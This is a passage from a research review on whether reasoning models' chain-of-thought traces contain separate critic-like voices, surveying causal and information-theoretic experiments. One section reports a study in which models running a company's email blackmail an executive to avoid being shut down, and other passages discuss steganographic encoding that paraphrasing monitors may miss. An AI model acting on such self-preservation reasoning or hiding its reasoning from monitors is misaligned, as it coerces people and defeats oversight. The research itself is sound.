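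Nguyen and colleagues directly tested this effect of reading by giving each agent a fixed window for both reading and writing, so every message from a peer left less room to think. Voting matched or beat debate in 93 percent of 980 settings, and debate was significantly better in 0.5 percent. Much of debate's disadvantage came from lack of room, since voting led by 42 points with a window of 1,200 tokens but by less than one point with 6,000.

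### What carries over to one trace

The closest comparison to voices in one trace comes from Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. They compared one continuous trace with several agents under the same cap on thinking tokens, using questions that require combining several facts. One multi-agent design had two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic, roles that Kim and colleagues' judge could plausibly find in a single trace. With 1,000 tokens, the single trace averaged 41.8 percent, the debate 38.8 and the team of roles 38.1. With 10,000, the averages were 42.6, 42.0 and 42.3. Results could vary by model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with debate on one of the two tests at most budgets.

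Tran and Kiela explain the advantage with a theorem of information theory. If C is everything the sender of a message has in its context, M is the message and Y is the right answer, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I stands for mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. A summary can't reveal more about the answer than the text it summarises. The theorem assumes a reader who makes perfect use of the full text, and real models don't. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70 percent of the context with random tokens, a chain of agents did better than the single trace.

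Within a single trace, the critic has access to the proposer's full text, with no need for summaries or duplicate messages. The main drawbacks of debate between agents therefore don't apply, so debate's poor performance against voting is weak evidence against voices in a trace. Tran and Kiela's result also doesn't establish that monologue is better, because their single traces came from models such as a distilled R1 and may have been full of apparent voices.

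Apparent debates within a trace also need a baseline. One that beats a single short attempt by four points has only matched the gain from the debates of Ferreira and colleagues, and a vote among separate attempts might do the same. Unlike separate voters, however, the model generates the second voice's answer with the first already in context. A mistake can therefore spread, and three proposals may provide much less evidence than three votes.

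Ferreira and colleagues assigned personas to their debaters and found that average accuracy fell from 84.4 to 81.9 percent. Trios of nearly identical personas did worst. More varied trios recovered part of the loss but still did worse than agents without personas. This is a reason for caution about diversity, which Kim and colleagues regard as a source of the reasoning models' success. However, Ferreira and colleagues tested small models instructed to play a part, so the result may not hold for voices that develop in training.

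### Testing for coordination

Information decomposition is a more direct test than accuracy of whether voices work together, because it measures what several sources jointly reveal about a target. Suppose two people each toss a coin, and a third wants to know whether the coins match. The third person needs both results, since either one alone gives no information about a match. Information that is available only from combined sources is called synergy. If both people had reported the same coin, their information would be redundant, and if only one had seen it, that person's information would be unique.

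For two sources X₁ and X₂ and a target Y, the decomposition is

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergy.

Researchers can measure the total information and the amount that each source gives alone. That makes three equations for four unknowns, so they have to add a definition of redundancy. A common definition is the smaller of the two single-source amounts. For the coins, both of these amounts are zero and the total is one bit, so the whole bit is synergy.

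Synergy can exist without any exchange, so a test for coordination needs shuffled data for comparison. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) builds such a test around a guessing game. Ten agents each choose a number, and the sum has to match a hidden target. They can't see one another's guesses and learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. If all ten respond in the same way, the group overshoots in one direction and then the other, so it helps if some agents adjust more than others.

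Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions: plain instructions, added personas, and personas with an instruction to think about what the others might do. The main measure was how well two agents' current guesses jointly predict their next ones, beyond what either guess predicts alone. One null model shuffles guesses among agents within a round, which destroys any lasting roles but keeps the round's total. Another rearranges the rounds, which disrupts coordination over time.

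The result depended on the null model. With guesses sorted into three bins and simple time trends removed, the plain and persona groups showed significant synergy, but the groups told to think about others did not (p = 0.991). Riedl then used a stricter baseline, a simulated agent that searches for the number by halving the range and ignores everyone else. Against that baseline, only the groups told to think about others showed significant synergy (p = 0.025). Riedl prefers the stricter test because it removes the synergy that agents produce just by following the same feedback. That is a good reason, but a p-value of 0.025 from one of several analyses of one game is modest support. Success rates also did not differ significantly between conditions.

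In a successor paper, *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) point out that the theory does not determine the parts, the target, the timescale or the measure of redundancy. Researchers have to justify each choice and check whether the result holds under a different one.

In a test of a Countdown trace, X₁ could record whether the proposer's latest result is above or below the target, X₂ whether the critic's reply recommends new numbers or a new operation, and Y what kind of attempt comes next. For the null, the researcher would replace each of the critic's replies in the data with one from another trace on the same puzzle, written after a result on the same side of the target. This keeps the critic's usual way of responding but breaks the link between a particular reply and the attempt that followed it.

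A single trace would provide far too little data. Even in Riedl's game, sorting each guess into two bins gives 16 possible combinations of two current guesses and two next ones, and three bins give 81. With few observations per combination, estimates of information tend to be too high. The researcher would have to pool many traces and assume that "the critic" means the same thing in all of them.

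Shared context causes a more serious problem. If the proposer writes 31 and the critic replies "not 32", the reply follows entirely from the proposal and the target. It adds no information to the proposal, so the synergy is zero. Riedl and Rosas make the general point that tightly coupled parts can only provide redundant information. Yet the critic's reply may still be essential despite the zero score, because a network can use a written verdict in ways that it can't use one it hasn't worked out yet.

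A positive score is also ambiguous, because a single speaker can produce synergy. Two premises in one author's proof can jointly imply a conclusion that neither implies alone. To suggest a second speaker, the score between proposer and critic would have to exceed the score between two arbitrary parts of the same trace, matched for length and position. A plan in the opening lines could also shape both the critic's reply and the next attempt, making the reply appear to influence that attempt when it did not.

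Riedl could deal with the shared feedback by simulating an agent that responds to nothing else, but a writer that has read the whole trace and has no separate perspectives is much harder to simulate. For Countdown, the flat lists from Lee and colleagues' small model are a partial substitute. If these lists showed as much synergy between attempt and verdict as R1's traces show between proposer and critic, the synergy in R1's traces would not be evidence that R1 has separate perspectives.

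## Deleting, altering and resampling parts of a trace

Measures of coordination describe a finished trace, so they can show which parts go together but not what would have happened without one of them. An experimenter has to change the text and see what the model does next to find that out. Results from such experiments differ for the lines that sound most like a second speaker. In some experiments, "wait" and similar sentences are among the most influential in a trace, while in others the model does about as well without them. Much of the difference comes from what the model is allowed to do after the change.

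### Answering at once or writing on

A quick way to test a sentence is to stop the trace just after it and make the model answer immediately. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) compared this with a slower method that lets the model finish its reasoning. They used a 14-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 and ten competition problems from the MATH dataset that the model solves 25 to 75 percent of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect trace, with an average length of 144 sentences.

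With immediate answers, calculations changed the answer most. But this test undervalues a sentence that starts a useful line of work, because the model has to answer before doing the work. In the slower method, the model writes 100 continuations from just before the sentence and 100 from just after it. Bogdan and colleagues set aside the continuations in which the model writes a similar sentence again, and then compare the final answers:

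importance = Σ_a P(a) ln [P(a) / Q(a)].

P(a) is the share of continuations that reach answer a without the sentence, and Q(a) is the share with it. If the model is right 50 percent of the time without a sentence and 80 percent with it, and its wrong answers are all the same, the sentence's importance is 0.22. The importance is also 0.22 if the sentence lowers accuracy from 50 to 20 percent, so a misleading objection can score as high as a good one.

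By this measure, sentences that state plans or express uncertainty matter more than those that calculate or recall facts. The uncertainty category includes backtracking, such as "Wait, I made a mistake earlier", so it covers much of what a reader would attribute to a critic.

One trace shows why the two methods differ. In it, the model has to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20, which overlooks a leading zero. Expected accuracy falls over several sentences, then rises sharply at sentence 13, where the model sets out to convert the number to decimal instead. The conversion leads to the correct answer, 19. Forcing an answer at sentence 13 misses that sentence's effect, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

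These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that critic-like sentences contribute nothing. But sentence 13 matters because it starts a conversion, which a monologue could do just as well.

### Which sentences the network reads again

Bogdan and colleagues also found that some of the model's attention heads, which they call "receiver heads", concentrate on a few earlier sentences. These sentences mostly plan, express uncertainty or check earlier work. Switching off receiver heads lowered accuracy more than switching off randomly chosen heads. Sentences that receive more of this attention tend to have larger effects in resampling, but the rank correlation is only 0.22, and a sentence's position in the trace also affects how much attention it gets.

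Attention alone doesn't show influence, so the researchers also stopped all later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every layer and head, and measured how the model's predictions changed for each later sentence. The results agree modestly with those from resampling, with a rank correlation that averages 0.20 overall and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

In the trace about binary digits, this method identifies a chain of self-correction. Sentence 12 proposes rechecking the answer of 20, sentence 43 notes a conflict with the new answer of 19, sentence 65 returns to the conflict, and sentence 66 explains the mistake. Blocking sentence 12 markedly affects sentences 43 and 66, and blocking sentence 43 markedly affects sentence 65. Rereading the earlier sentences would be enough to produce this chain without a persistent critic, even though a reader could easily hear a single critic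 pursuing a complaint for more than 50 sentences.

Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge two limits that become more serious for questions about voices. First, an outcome may be overdetermined. If two separate checks would each catch an error, removing only one changes nothing, but removing both does. Second, blocking attention puts the network in a condition that did not occur in training, so part of the measured effect may come from the disruption itself.

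### When a deleted objection comes back

After an objection is deleted from a trace, the model may raise it again a few lines later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore measure an idea's "resilience", the number of times they have to remove it before it stops reappearing. Whenever a similar sentence reappears, they resample from that point. They then recalculate the importance of the original sentence using only continuations in which the idea never reappears.

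Macar and colleagues tried this on a scenario in which a model runs a company's email, learns that the company is about to shut it down, and discovers that the executive responsible is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail. Some sentences, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", sound more like a speaker with motives than almost anything in a mathematics trace. Yet such sentences stopped reappearing after about one to four rounds of removal, and their absence hardly changed the outcome (an importance of about 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences containing plans for the blackmail had larger effects. Macar and colleagues call this a null finding about one scenario and don't claim it settles whether models act to preserve themselves.

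Their method selects continuations by what happens later in them, which is a weakness when studying voices. A continuation that never mentions a plan to threaten the executive is unlikely to end in a threat, so planning sentences are almost bound to score high. If the voice being tested were a critic, the same filter would favour continuations in which the model got the problem right early and had nothing to object to.

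When an experimenter deletes an objection from a trace and runs the model again, the network recomputes its activations from whatever is left, so any state that depended on the deleted lines is gone. If the objection returns, the model must have produced it from the question, the remaining text and its training. Its return therefore does not show that the critic persists.

Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences, including doubts and ethical concerns such as "But is that ethical?", which comes close to giving the model a critic. Sentences written by hand or taken from other traces hardly changed how often the model resorted to blackmail. When the researchers instead sampled many possible next sentences from the model itself and inserted those with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger, and some kinds of sentence eliminated blackmail altogether. The researchers conclude that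 inserting text the model would not have written at that point, which they call off-policy text, tends to understate the influence of reasoning.

That is a good reason to prefer the model's own text, but the comparison may also reflect a difference in content. The model's own "However, that's speculative" responds to the plan just before it, while the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could go anywhere. In mathematics, handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the next few words in only 9 percent of cases, compared with 32 percent for the model's own sentences.

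Another experiment in the same study bears on whether a critic has standards of its own. The 14-billion-parameter distilled R1 answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that favoured a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. The hint made the model more likely to choose the wrong answer and made it write "Wait" 30 percent less often. An independent critic would not object less often in this situation unless it also trusted the hint.

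### Attribution within a single trace

Resampling a trace of 144 sentences, with 100 continuations for each, requires generating more than 14,000 continuations. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) describes AttriCoT, a method that needs less computation because it generates no new text. It deletes one segment at a time, leaves the rest of the trace unchanged, and measures the probability the model assigns to each later segment. A single pass through the network shows how one deletion affects all the later segments.

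AttriCoT then fits a linear model for each segment t:

average log probability of t = γ_t + Σ_s α_(s,t) [part s of the question is present] + Σ_τ β_(τ,t) [earlier segment τ is present].

Each bracket equals 1 if the text is present and 0 if it isn't, so β_(τ,t) is the influence of segment τ on segment t. If the tokens of a critic's reply have a typical probability of 0.5 with the proposal and 0.1 without it, the proposal's influence on the reply is about ln 0.5 − ln 0.1 = 1.6.

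Most earlier methods measured only influence on the final answer. AttriCoT measures influence between every pair of segments, and the experimenter decides what counts as a segment. An experimenter could treat each voice's whole turn as a segment and test whether the critic's turns depend more on its own earlier turns than on the proposer's. The test would have to account for shared wording, since one turn that starts with "wait" may make another such turn more likely.

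To evaluate AttriCoT, Wei and colleagues removed the segments it ranked highest and measured how much the probability of later text fell. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, AttriCoT scored 3 to 19 percent higher, depending on the model, than the better version of the attention-blocking method from *Thought Anchors*. This test somewhat favours AttriCoT because the method was fitted to the same kind of deletion.

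AttriCoT requires less computation but has two limitations. It adds up separate influences, which can't represent overdetermination, so two checks that duplicate each other may both appear unimportant. It also keeps the later text fixed, so it measures how well the old continuation fits the edited trace. Testing whether the model would have noticed an error without its critic still requires resampling, because the model has to generate new text.

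### Steps that leave the answer unchanged

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, go back to immediate answers but try to deal with overdetermination. They test each step once with the preceding text intact and once after altering the numbers in that text. A step that looks useless after a sound derivation may still be able to support the answer after a faulty one. Their True-Thinking Score is

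TTS = ½ (|necessity effect| + |sufficiency effect|).

Each effect is how much altering the step changes the probability of the model's original answer. The necessity effect is measured with the intact text and the sufficiency effect with the altered text. Suppose that with intact text the probability is 0.95 for the original step and 0.93 for an altered one, a difference of 0.02. With altered text, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.20, a difference of 0.40. The score is the average of the two effects, ½ (0.02 + 0.40) = 0.21, while the necessity effect alone is only 0.02.

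Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it has little effect on the answer, which they define as a score of 0.005 or less. On MATH, decorative steps make up nearly 60 percent of the steps for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35 percent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 percent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most decorative steps are calculations, so low scores are not limited to lines that sound like conversation.

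The pruning results support the ranking. When the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces and asked the model for an answer again, accuracy stayed close to its original level. When they removed the highest-scoring steps, accuracy fell quickly. They also trained a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on 300 pruned traces. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88 percent while its traces shrank by a third, from 732 tokens to 488. The abstract incorrectly gives this reduction as 66 percent.

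The score is less suitable for voices. Zhao and colleagues alter a step by adding or subtracting 1, 2 or 3 from its numbers, but a turn such as "Wait, that can't be right" has no numbers, so they delete it instead. A low score for a calculation therefore means that changing its numbers has little effect on the model, while a low score for a verbal objection means that removing it has little effect. When they alter the preceding text, they change only numbers, which leaves earlier verbal objections in place. For common-sense questions, they had GPT-5 write a subtly wrong version of each step. This might also work for verbal turns in mathematics.

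A larger problem is that the model has to answer right after the step. The measured effect of a sentence that starts a check therefore leaves out what the check would have found, just as the measured effect of sentence 13 left out the conversion to decimal. This accounts for much of the apparent conflict with *Thought Anchors*, since a "wait" can change the later reasoning without changing the current answer.

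Zhao and colleagues' result about finished checks is harder to explain away. In some traces, the model wrote a correct check, ignored it and followed an earlier error that the researchers had introduced, so a critic's lines can be correct and complete without having any effect. Steering the check's activations towards those typical of high-scoring steps corrected at most about 51 percent of these cases.

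### Banning the word "wait"

If the conversational words themselves improved the reasoning, a model that couldn't write them should reason worse. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!* using NoWait, a method that makes certain words almost impossible for the model to produce. The list includes "wait", "hmm", "but", "however", "alternatively", "check", "verify" and "maybe". The table shows accuracy before and after the ban on one set of problems from the AMC, a school mathematics competition, and two sets from the harder AIME.

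| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5% | 73.3 → 71.3% | 66.7 → 68.0% | 16–31% |
| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus | 90.0 → 96.0% | 70.0 → 69.3% | 59.3 → 62.7% | 23–28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7% | 81.3 → 83.3% | 66.7 → 64.4% | 13–16% |

Accuracy barely changed on the AIME, which has only 30 problems a year, so a two-point difference is less than one problem. Some of the gains may come from the length limit, since Wang and colleagues counted any trace that reached 32,768 tokens as wrong, and shorter traces reach it less often. The reasoning still mattered, because when they prompted the models to skip it, QwQ-32B's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 66.7 to 40.0 percent.

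Removing a word may not remove the check it introduces, because the model can start the check in another way. Suppose that after an intermediate result the next word is "Wait" with probability 0.5, "Substituting" with probability 0.2 and "So" with probability 0.3, and that only the first two lead to a check. Banning "Wait" raises the probability of "Substituting" to 0.4 and of "So" to 0.6, so the probability of a check falls from 0.7 to 0.4.

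Wang and colleagues found this in the traces. On one AMC problem, Qwen3-32B under the ban still discarded a false root and substituted its solution into both original equations. Without the ban, it went through essentially the same algebra five times. Lee and colleagues' small Countdown model also checked its work without such words.

The ban hurt distilled models more. Smaller Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, lost over 12 points on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues suggest that models trained by imitation depend more on the structure of the traces they learned from. That would fit the useful-format account, with "wait" as a cue that a distilled model needs. But the Qwen3 model that was less affected was trained with reinforcement learning and has 32 billion parameters, so either training or size could explain the difference.

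Results also varied for models that handle more than text. Kimi-VL, which reasons about images, lost 7 points on one test when the ban shortened its traces by 60 percent. Overall, NoWait is good evidence that large text models don't need these particular words. It doesn't show that they can do without objections, because objections could still appear in other words.

### Whether changes of strategy help

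A word such as "wait" doesn't guarantee a real change of direction. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for traces in which the model abandons one strategy for another. They trained models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with reinforcement learning and collected more than a million traces at successive stages of training. The tasks were mathematics, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of the way. GPT-4o judged whether each trace contained a shift, and on mathematics it agreed well with human raters (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect).

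D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found shifts in only about 6.3 percent of traces, and accuracy was typically lower in those traces. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found an average of 6.9 perspective shifts per R1 trace on graduate-level science questions. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's models are much smaller than R1, and the two studies define shifts differently. Kim and colleagues' judge counted almost any move to a new idea, whereas d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro recorded a shift only if the trace contained certain cue words and the judge was confident.

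As with conflict in Kim and colleagues' mediation analysis, the lower accuracy needn't mean that shifts do harm. Nearly a third of the traces also come from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved, so a change of strategy there had little chance to succeed. Still, if spontaneous shifts were a dependable form of self-correction, they should help at least when the model is uncertain. The researchers measured uncertainty by the entropy of each next-token prediction,

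H = −Σ_v p(v) log p(v),

which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. Even when entropy was high, spontaneous shifts did not become reliably helpful.

Shifts that the researchers triggered did help. After the model had finished, they asked it again with an added line that began "Wait, we need to reconsider". Among uncertain cases, this raised accuracy by 8.41 points on a 500-problem version of MATH and by less on the other two tasks. The useful-format account predicts such a gain because the cue came from the researchers, not from a critic inside the model. But the model also got a second attempt, so the gain needs to be compared with the gain from a second attempt without the cue.

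### Comparing a cut with its neighbours

A deletion can look harmless or harmful just because of where it falls, so Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compare each cut with others in the same trace. They studied steps that a model writes after it has apparently settled on an answer, which they located by reading the answer's probability from the activations. If such a step is only padding, stopping there and asking for an answer should do less harm than stopping elsewhere.

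Across 2,088 traces, accuracy was 7.8 points higher after a cut at one of these steps than after a cut at a random step, but only 2.8 points higher than after a cut one or two steps away. A random cut often falls early, before the model has done the necessary work, so most of the 7.8-point advantage probably reflects the cut's position in the trace. The 2.8-point advantage also varied by task. It was 8.0 points on logical deduction puzzles and about zero on MATH problems and graduate-level science questions.

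In a second test, Li and colleagues replaced one step of the trace with irrelevant text of equal length from another trace. Replacing an apparently idle step lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, compared with 2.0 for a neighbouring step and 2.1 for a random one. The differences are statistically significant, but all three effects are so small that an experiment that deletes one objection at a time could easily miss the contribution of a critic that objects ten times.

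### Deleting a whole voice

A more direct experiment would delete all of one voice's segments and compare the result with that of deleting an equally long portion elsewhere in the trace. None of the studies by Bogdan, Macar, Wei, Zhao, Wang, d'Aliberti or Li and their colleagues does this. Zhao and colleagues come closest, since they prune many steps together, but they choose the steps by score rather than by speaker.

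Countdown would suit the experiment because a program can recognise both arithmetic slips, such as 30 − 25 + 3 = 9, and broken rules, such as using a number twice or leaving one out. Suppose readers hear two critics in a set of traces, a recalculator who goes over the sums and a rule-keeper who watches which numbers the solver has used. Because both voices check the work, a general decline in checking would affect both, which would distinguish it from the loss of one voice.

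The experimenter would take an unfinished trace, delete all of one critic's turns, and add an error at the end. To keep the text on-policy, the error should come from another of the model's own continuations of the same trace. The model would then continue the trace many times, and a program would record how often the model fails to correct the error. Because the program scores only new text, a decline in checking can't simply result from how the turns were labelled.

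Each deletion of a critic's text needs a matched deletion of text that belongs to neither critic. The matched deletion should remove the same number of segments from nearby positions, and those segments should be about as long as the critic's and contain as many discourse markers and useful results. Since no match will be perfect, several matched deletions would be safer than one.

With invented numbers, a clear result might look like this:

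| Text deleted | Arithmetic slips missed | Broken rules missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% |
| Recalculator's turns | 34% | 24% |
| Matched text for the recalculator | 14% | 23% |
| Rule-keeper's turns | 15% | 47% |
| Matched text for the rule-keeper | 13% | 25% |

Compared with deleting matched text, deleting the recalculator raises the rate of missed slips by 20 points and missed rules by 1 point. Deleting the rule-keeper raises missed slips by 2 points and missed rules by 22. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. If only one deletion had a selective effect, it might be because one kind of error is easier to miss in any damaged trace. That can't explain why each deletion mainly affects a different kind of error.

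Real effects may be much smaller. If the model misses about 20 percent of errors, an experimenter would need roughly 2,800 independent continuations per condition to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 3 percentage points. Continuations of the same trace resemble one another, so the total would have to be larger and cover many traces. Testing whether one deletion has a larger effect than the other would require even more continuations.

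A double dissociation could arise even without separate perspectives. Language models tend to continue patterns in their context, and a trace without rule checks gives them no such pattern to continue. The experimenter could test this explanation by filling the gaps with rule checks from traces on other puzzles, much as Li and colleagues used text from other traces. If these checks fully restored performance, the rule-keeper's own history in the trace would have added nothing, and the useful-format account would be enough to explain the result.

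## Separating wording from content

Deleting a critic's lines removes both the checks and the conversational wording around them. A paraphrase control changes only the wording. The experimenter takes a trace that reads like dialogue, rewrites it as a flat monologue with the same steps, returns it to the model and compares the answers. Here is an invented, unfinished trace for the earlier Countdown puzzle, with the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target 32:

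> Let's try 30 + 4 = 34, then 34 − 3 = 31. Hmm, that's not 32. And wait, we never used the 25! What about 30 − 25 = 5?

As a monologue, it might read:

> 30 + 4 − 3 = 31, which misses the target of 32 and leaves out the 25. The next attempt starts with 30 − 25 = 5.

Both versions contain a failed attempt, two checks and the start of a new attempt. If the model solves the puzzle equally often from either version, the "hmm" and "wait" had no effect here. If it does worse from the monologue, the wording had an effect, though perhaps only by prompting the model to keep checking.

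Wording can't be separated perfectly from content. "Wait" sometimes retracts the previous step, and a retraction is content, so the monologue has to state that the step was wrong. The monologue above also alternates between attempts and verdicts, as the dialogue does. If it works as well as the dialogue, the conversational words don't matter, but the alternation still might.

### Paraphrased traces

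Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced this control for traces in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They were testing whether a model could store useful information in its choice of words, in a form people can't read, and were not studying voices. Their 175-billion-parameter model, which predated today's reasoning models, wrote traces of about four sentences on eight multiple-choice tests. A language model paraphrased the first sentence of a trace, then the first two, and so on. Each time, the original model continued from the paraphrase and gave an answer. Accuracy stayed close to that of the original traces on almost all the tests.

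Paraphrasing a trace can noticeably lower accuracy only where the trace was raising it. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, writing a trace raised accuracy by 15 points. On the other seven tests it added less than 5 points, and on one of them it lowered accuracy by almost 5. Most of the evidence therefore comes from AQuA. The traces that Lanham and colleagues print are also plain exposition, so paraphrasing them only replaced one monologue with another. In a footnote, they mention the idea that a careful style might lead a model to imitate "a more cautious or thoughtful agent", which resembles the useful-format account. They cite earlier evidence against this idea but did not test it.

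Rewording more recent traces also has little effect on accuracy. In *Conceptual Steganography* (2026), rewritten traces with the marked final answer removed kept accuracy within about 1 percent, while omitting the trace lowered it by 20 to 33 points on GPQA and 28 to 43 on the 500-problem version of MATH. Because these traces contribute so much to accuracy, the small effect of rewording is more informative than it was in 2023. But a trace can state its result before the marked answer, so some of the agreement may come from the model copying that result.

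Another version of the test trains a model on paraphrased traces to see whether it learns as much from them. Roger (2025) did this in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* with mathematics traces from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the paraphrasing did not hurt performance. A commenter on the post proposed a stricter test, in which a second model paraphrases each chunk while Claude is still writing, so that Claude only ever reads the paraphrases. The commenter noted that an exploratory attempt had brought "bad news".

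The two results are compatible because only the model trained on paraphrases has learned to continue from text in that style. The other first encounters paraphrases in the middle of a trace. The failure could mean that Claude relied on its own wording, or only that it works less well with unfamiliar text. Success is also ambiguous, because some of what the original wording carried may survive. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) warns that paraphrasing can't reliably remove all of it. The same limit affects the training test Anthropic used in its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6.

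### Keeping the form and breaking the content

The reverse control keeps the form of a trace but breaks its content. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Semantics* with mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a log of the steps the A* search algorithm took through it, and the resulting path. For the "swapped" data, the researchers shuffled the logs among the mazes, so each maze came with a well-formed log from a different maze but kept its own correct path.

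The researchers trained networks of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 examples. They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model, on 50,000 examples with the logs written out in English. The table shows the percentage of mazes solved, both for the type used in training and for an unfamiliar type with long corridors.

| Training data | From scratch, familiar mazes | From scratch, unfamiliar mazes | Qwen3-8B, familiar mazes | Qwen3-8B, unfamiliar mazes |
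|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Correct traces | 79.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Swapped traces | 83.3 | 52.6 | 98.0 | 76.6 |

Networks trained from scratch on swapped traces did about as well as those trained on correct traces and far better than those trained on answers alone. Yet the networks trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid search of the maze they were given. With a different type of training maze, swapped traces did much better than correct ones, scoring 89.1 percent against 56.2 on familiar mazes, and a second training run gave a similar result. When the researchers swapped only some of the traces, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the swapped share increased. They suggest that consistency matters more than correctness.

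The results were different for the pretrained model. On the unfamiliar mazes, training on correct traces scored 21 points higher than training on answers alone, and training on swapped traces scored slightly lower. Valmeekam and colleagues consider these results largely consistent with the others, because training on swapped traces greatly improved on the original Qwen3-8B, which solved only about 1 percent of the mazes. But they acknowledge in a footnote that the original model may have needed to learn little more than the answer format. Training on answers alone is the better baseline because it also teaches the format. Even correct traces didn't always beat that baseline. On cave-like mazes, the model solved 61.5 percent after training on answers alone, 53.4 percent after training on correct traces and 38.1 percent after training on swapped traces.

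### Why the small models may be a special case

A network trained from scratch learns only from its training data. In the swapped data, the log never helps predict the path, so the network can learn to write a log and ignore its content. The log's extra tokens may still help by giving the network more computation before it answers. A pretrained model has already learned from trillions of tokens that later text usually depends on earlier text, so it's likely to use whatever a trace contains.

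Extra length also doesn't seem to help every model. Lanham and colleagues replaced a large model's traces with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest trace for each question, and found no gain in accuracy. Any accuracy gain from that model's traces therefore depended on their text, not just their length.

The maze networks are also a poor model of conversation. Their vocabulary has 944 tokens for cells, costs and search operations, and their logs contain nothing like "wait" or an objection. Experiments with them show that the form of a trace can help even when its content is irrelevant, but they can't show that dialogue is such a form. Valmeekam and colleagues claim only that intermediate text need not have an interpretable meaning, which leaves open that it sometimes does.

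### What students learn from a teacher's style

Distillation allows a similar test on pretrained models and ordinary language. In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) analysed 17,000 successful traces from a reasoning model and identified four kinds of phrase that mark a change of direction, signalling a realisation ("Wait"), a check ("Let me check"), a new approach ("What if") or a synthesis ("Now I see how"). They then prompted GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, to write traces in this style, and kept about 18,000 that reached the right answer. For comparison, they used an equal number of traces from R1.

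They trained three smaller models on each set. They also made two altered sets, one in which the imitation traces ended in wrong answers and one with no traces. The table gives the percentage scores on the 500-problem version of MATH.

| Training data | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 8B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 36.4 | 52.8 | 76.8 |
| Questions and answers, no traces | 40.6 | 56.2 | 78.8 |
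| Imitation traces, wrong answers | 48.2 | 62.8 | 80.2 |
| Imitation traces, right answers | 64.2 | 77.0 | 83.4 |
| R1 traces | 68.4 | 78.2 | 89.0 |

Training on the imitation traces worked almost as well as training on R1's for the two smaller students. The prompt for these traces asked GPT-4o to check intermediate results, try alternative approaches and backtrack often, as well as to use certain phrases. With this prompt, GPT-4o's own score on the same test rose from 75.4 to 81.2 percent. The students therefore received useful steps along with the style, so their close scores don't establish that they learned mostly style. Lippmann and Yang did not train a student on plain GPT-4o traces, so their results don't establish how much the conversational manner added. Comparing matched models trained on dialogue and on monologue would measure this.

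In the traces with wrong answers, the reasoning is correct until the answer, so Lippmann and Yang don't claim that style alone improves reasoning. Even so, the wrong endings lowered the scores of the two smaller students by 14 to 16 points. *Shape of Thought* (2026) reports a similar benefit from traces that all end in wrong answers, which can even be better training data than solutions written by people. One proposed reason is that text from another language model is closer to what the student would write itself.

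Imitation can also transfer the style of reasoning without its function. In a comparison of 14 models, *Hán Dān Xué Bú (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* found that reasoning models' effort increased with problem difficulty much as human effort does. Distilled students, which are trained on a teacher model's traces, copied the length of the traces but lost much of this pattern. A student may likewise write "wait" without doing the check that followed it in the teacher's traces.

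Changing a teacher's style can make its traces harder to learn from. In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) steered a teacher model towards a mixture of four styles, with little effect on its own accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, three of the four student models trained on these traces scored about 9 to 11 percent lower than when trained on the ordinary traces. One style was dense with jargon, and another read like thinking aloud without backtracking. The other two also changed the content, by adding a digression or a false start. Digressions lowered accuracy on GSM8K the most, by up to 32 percent for one student, although the teacher scored highest in that style.

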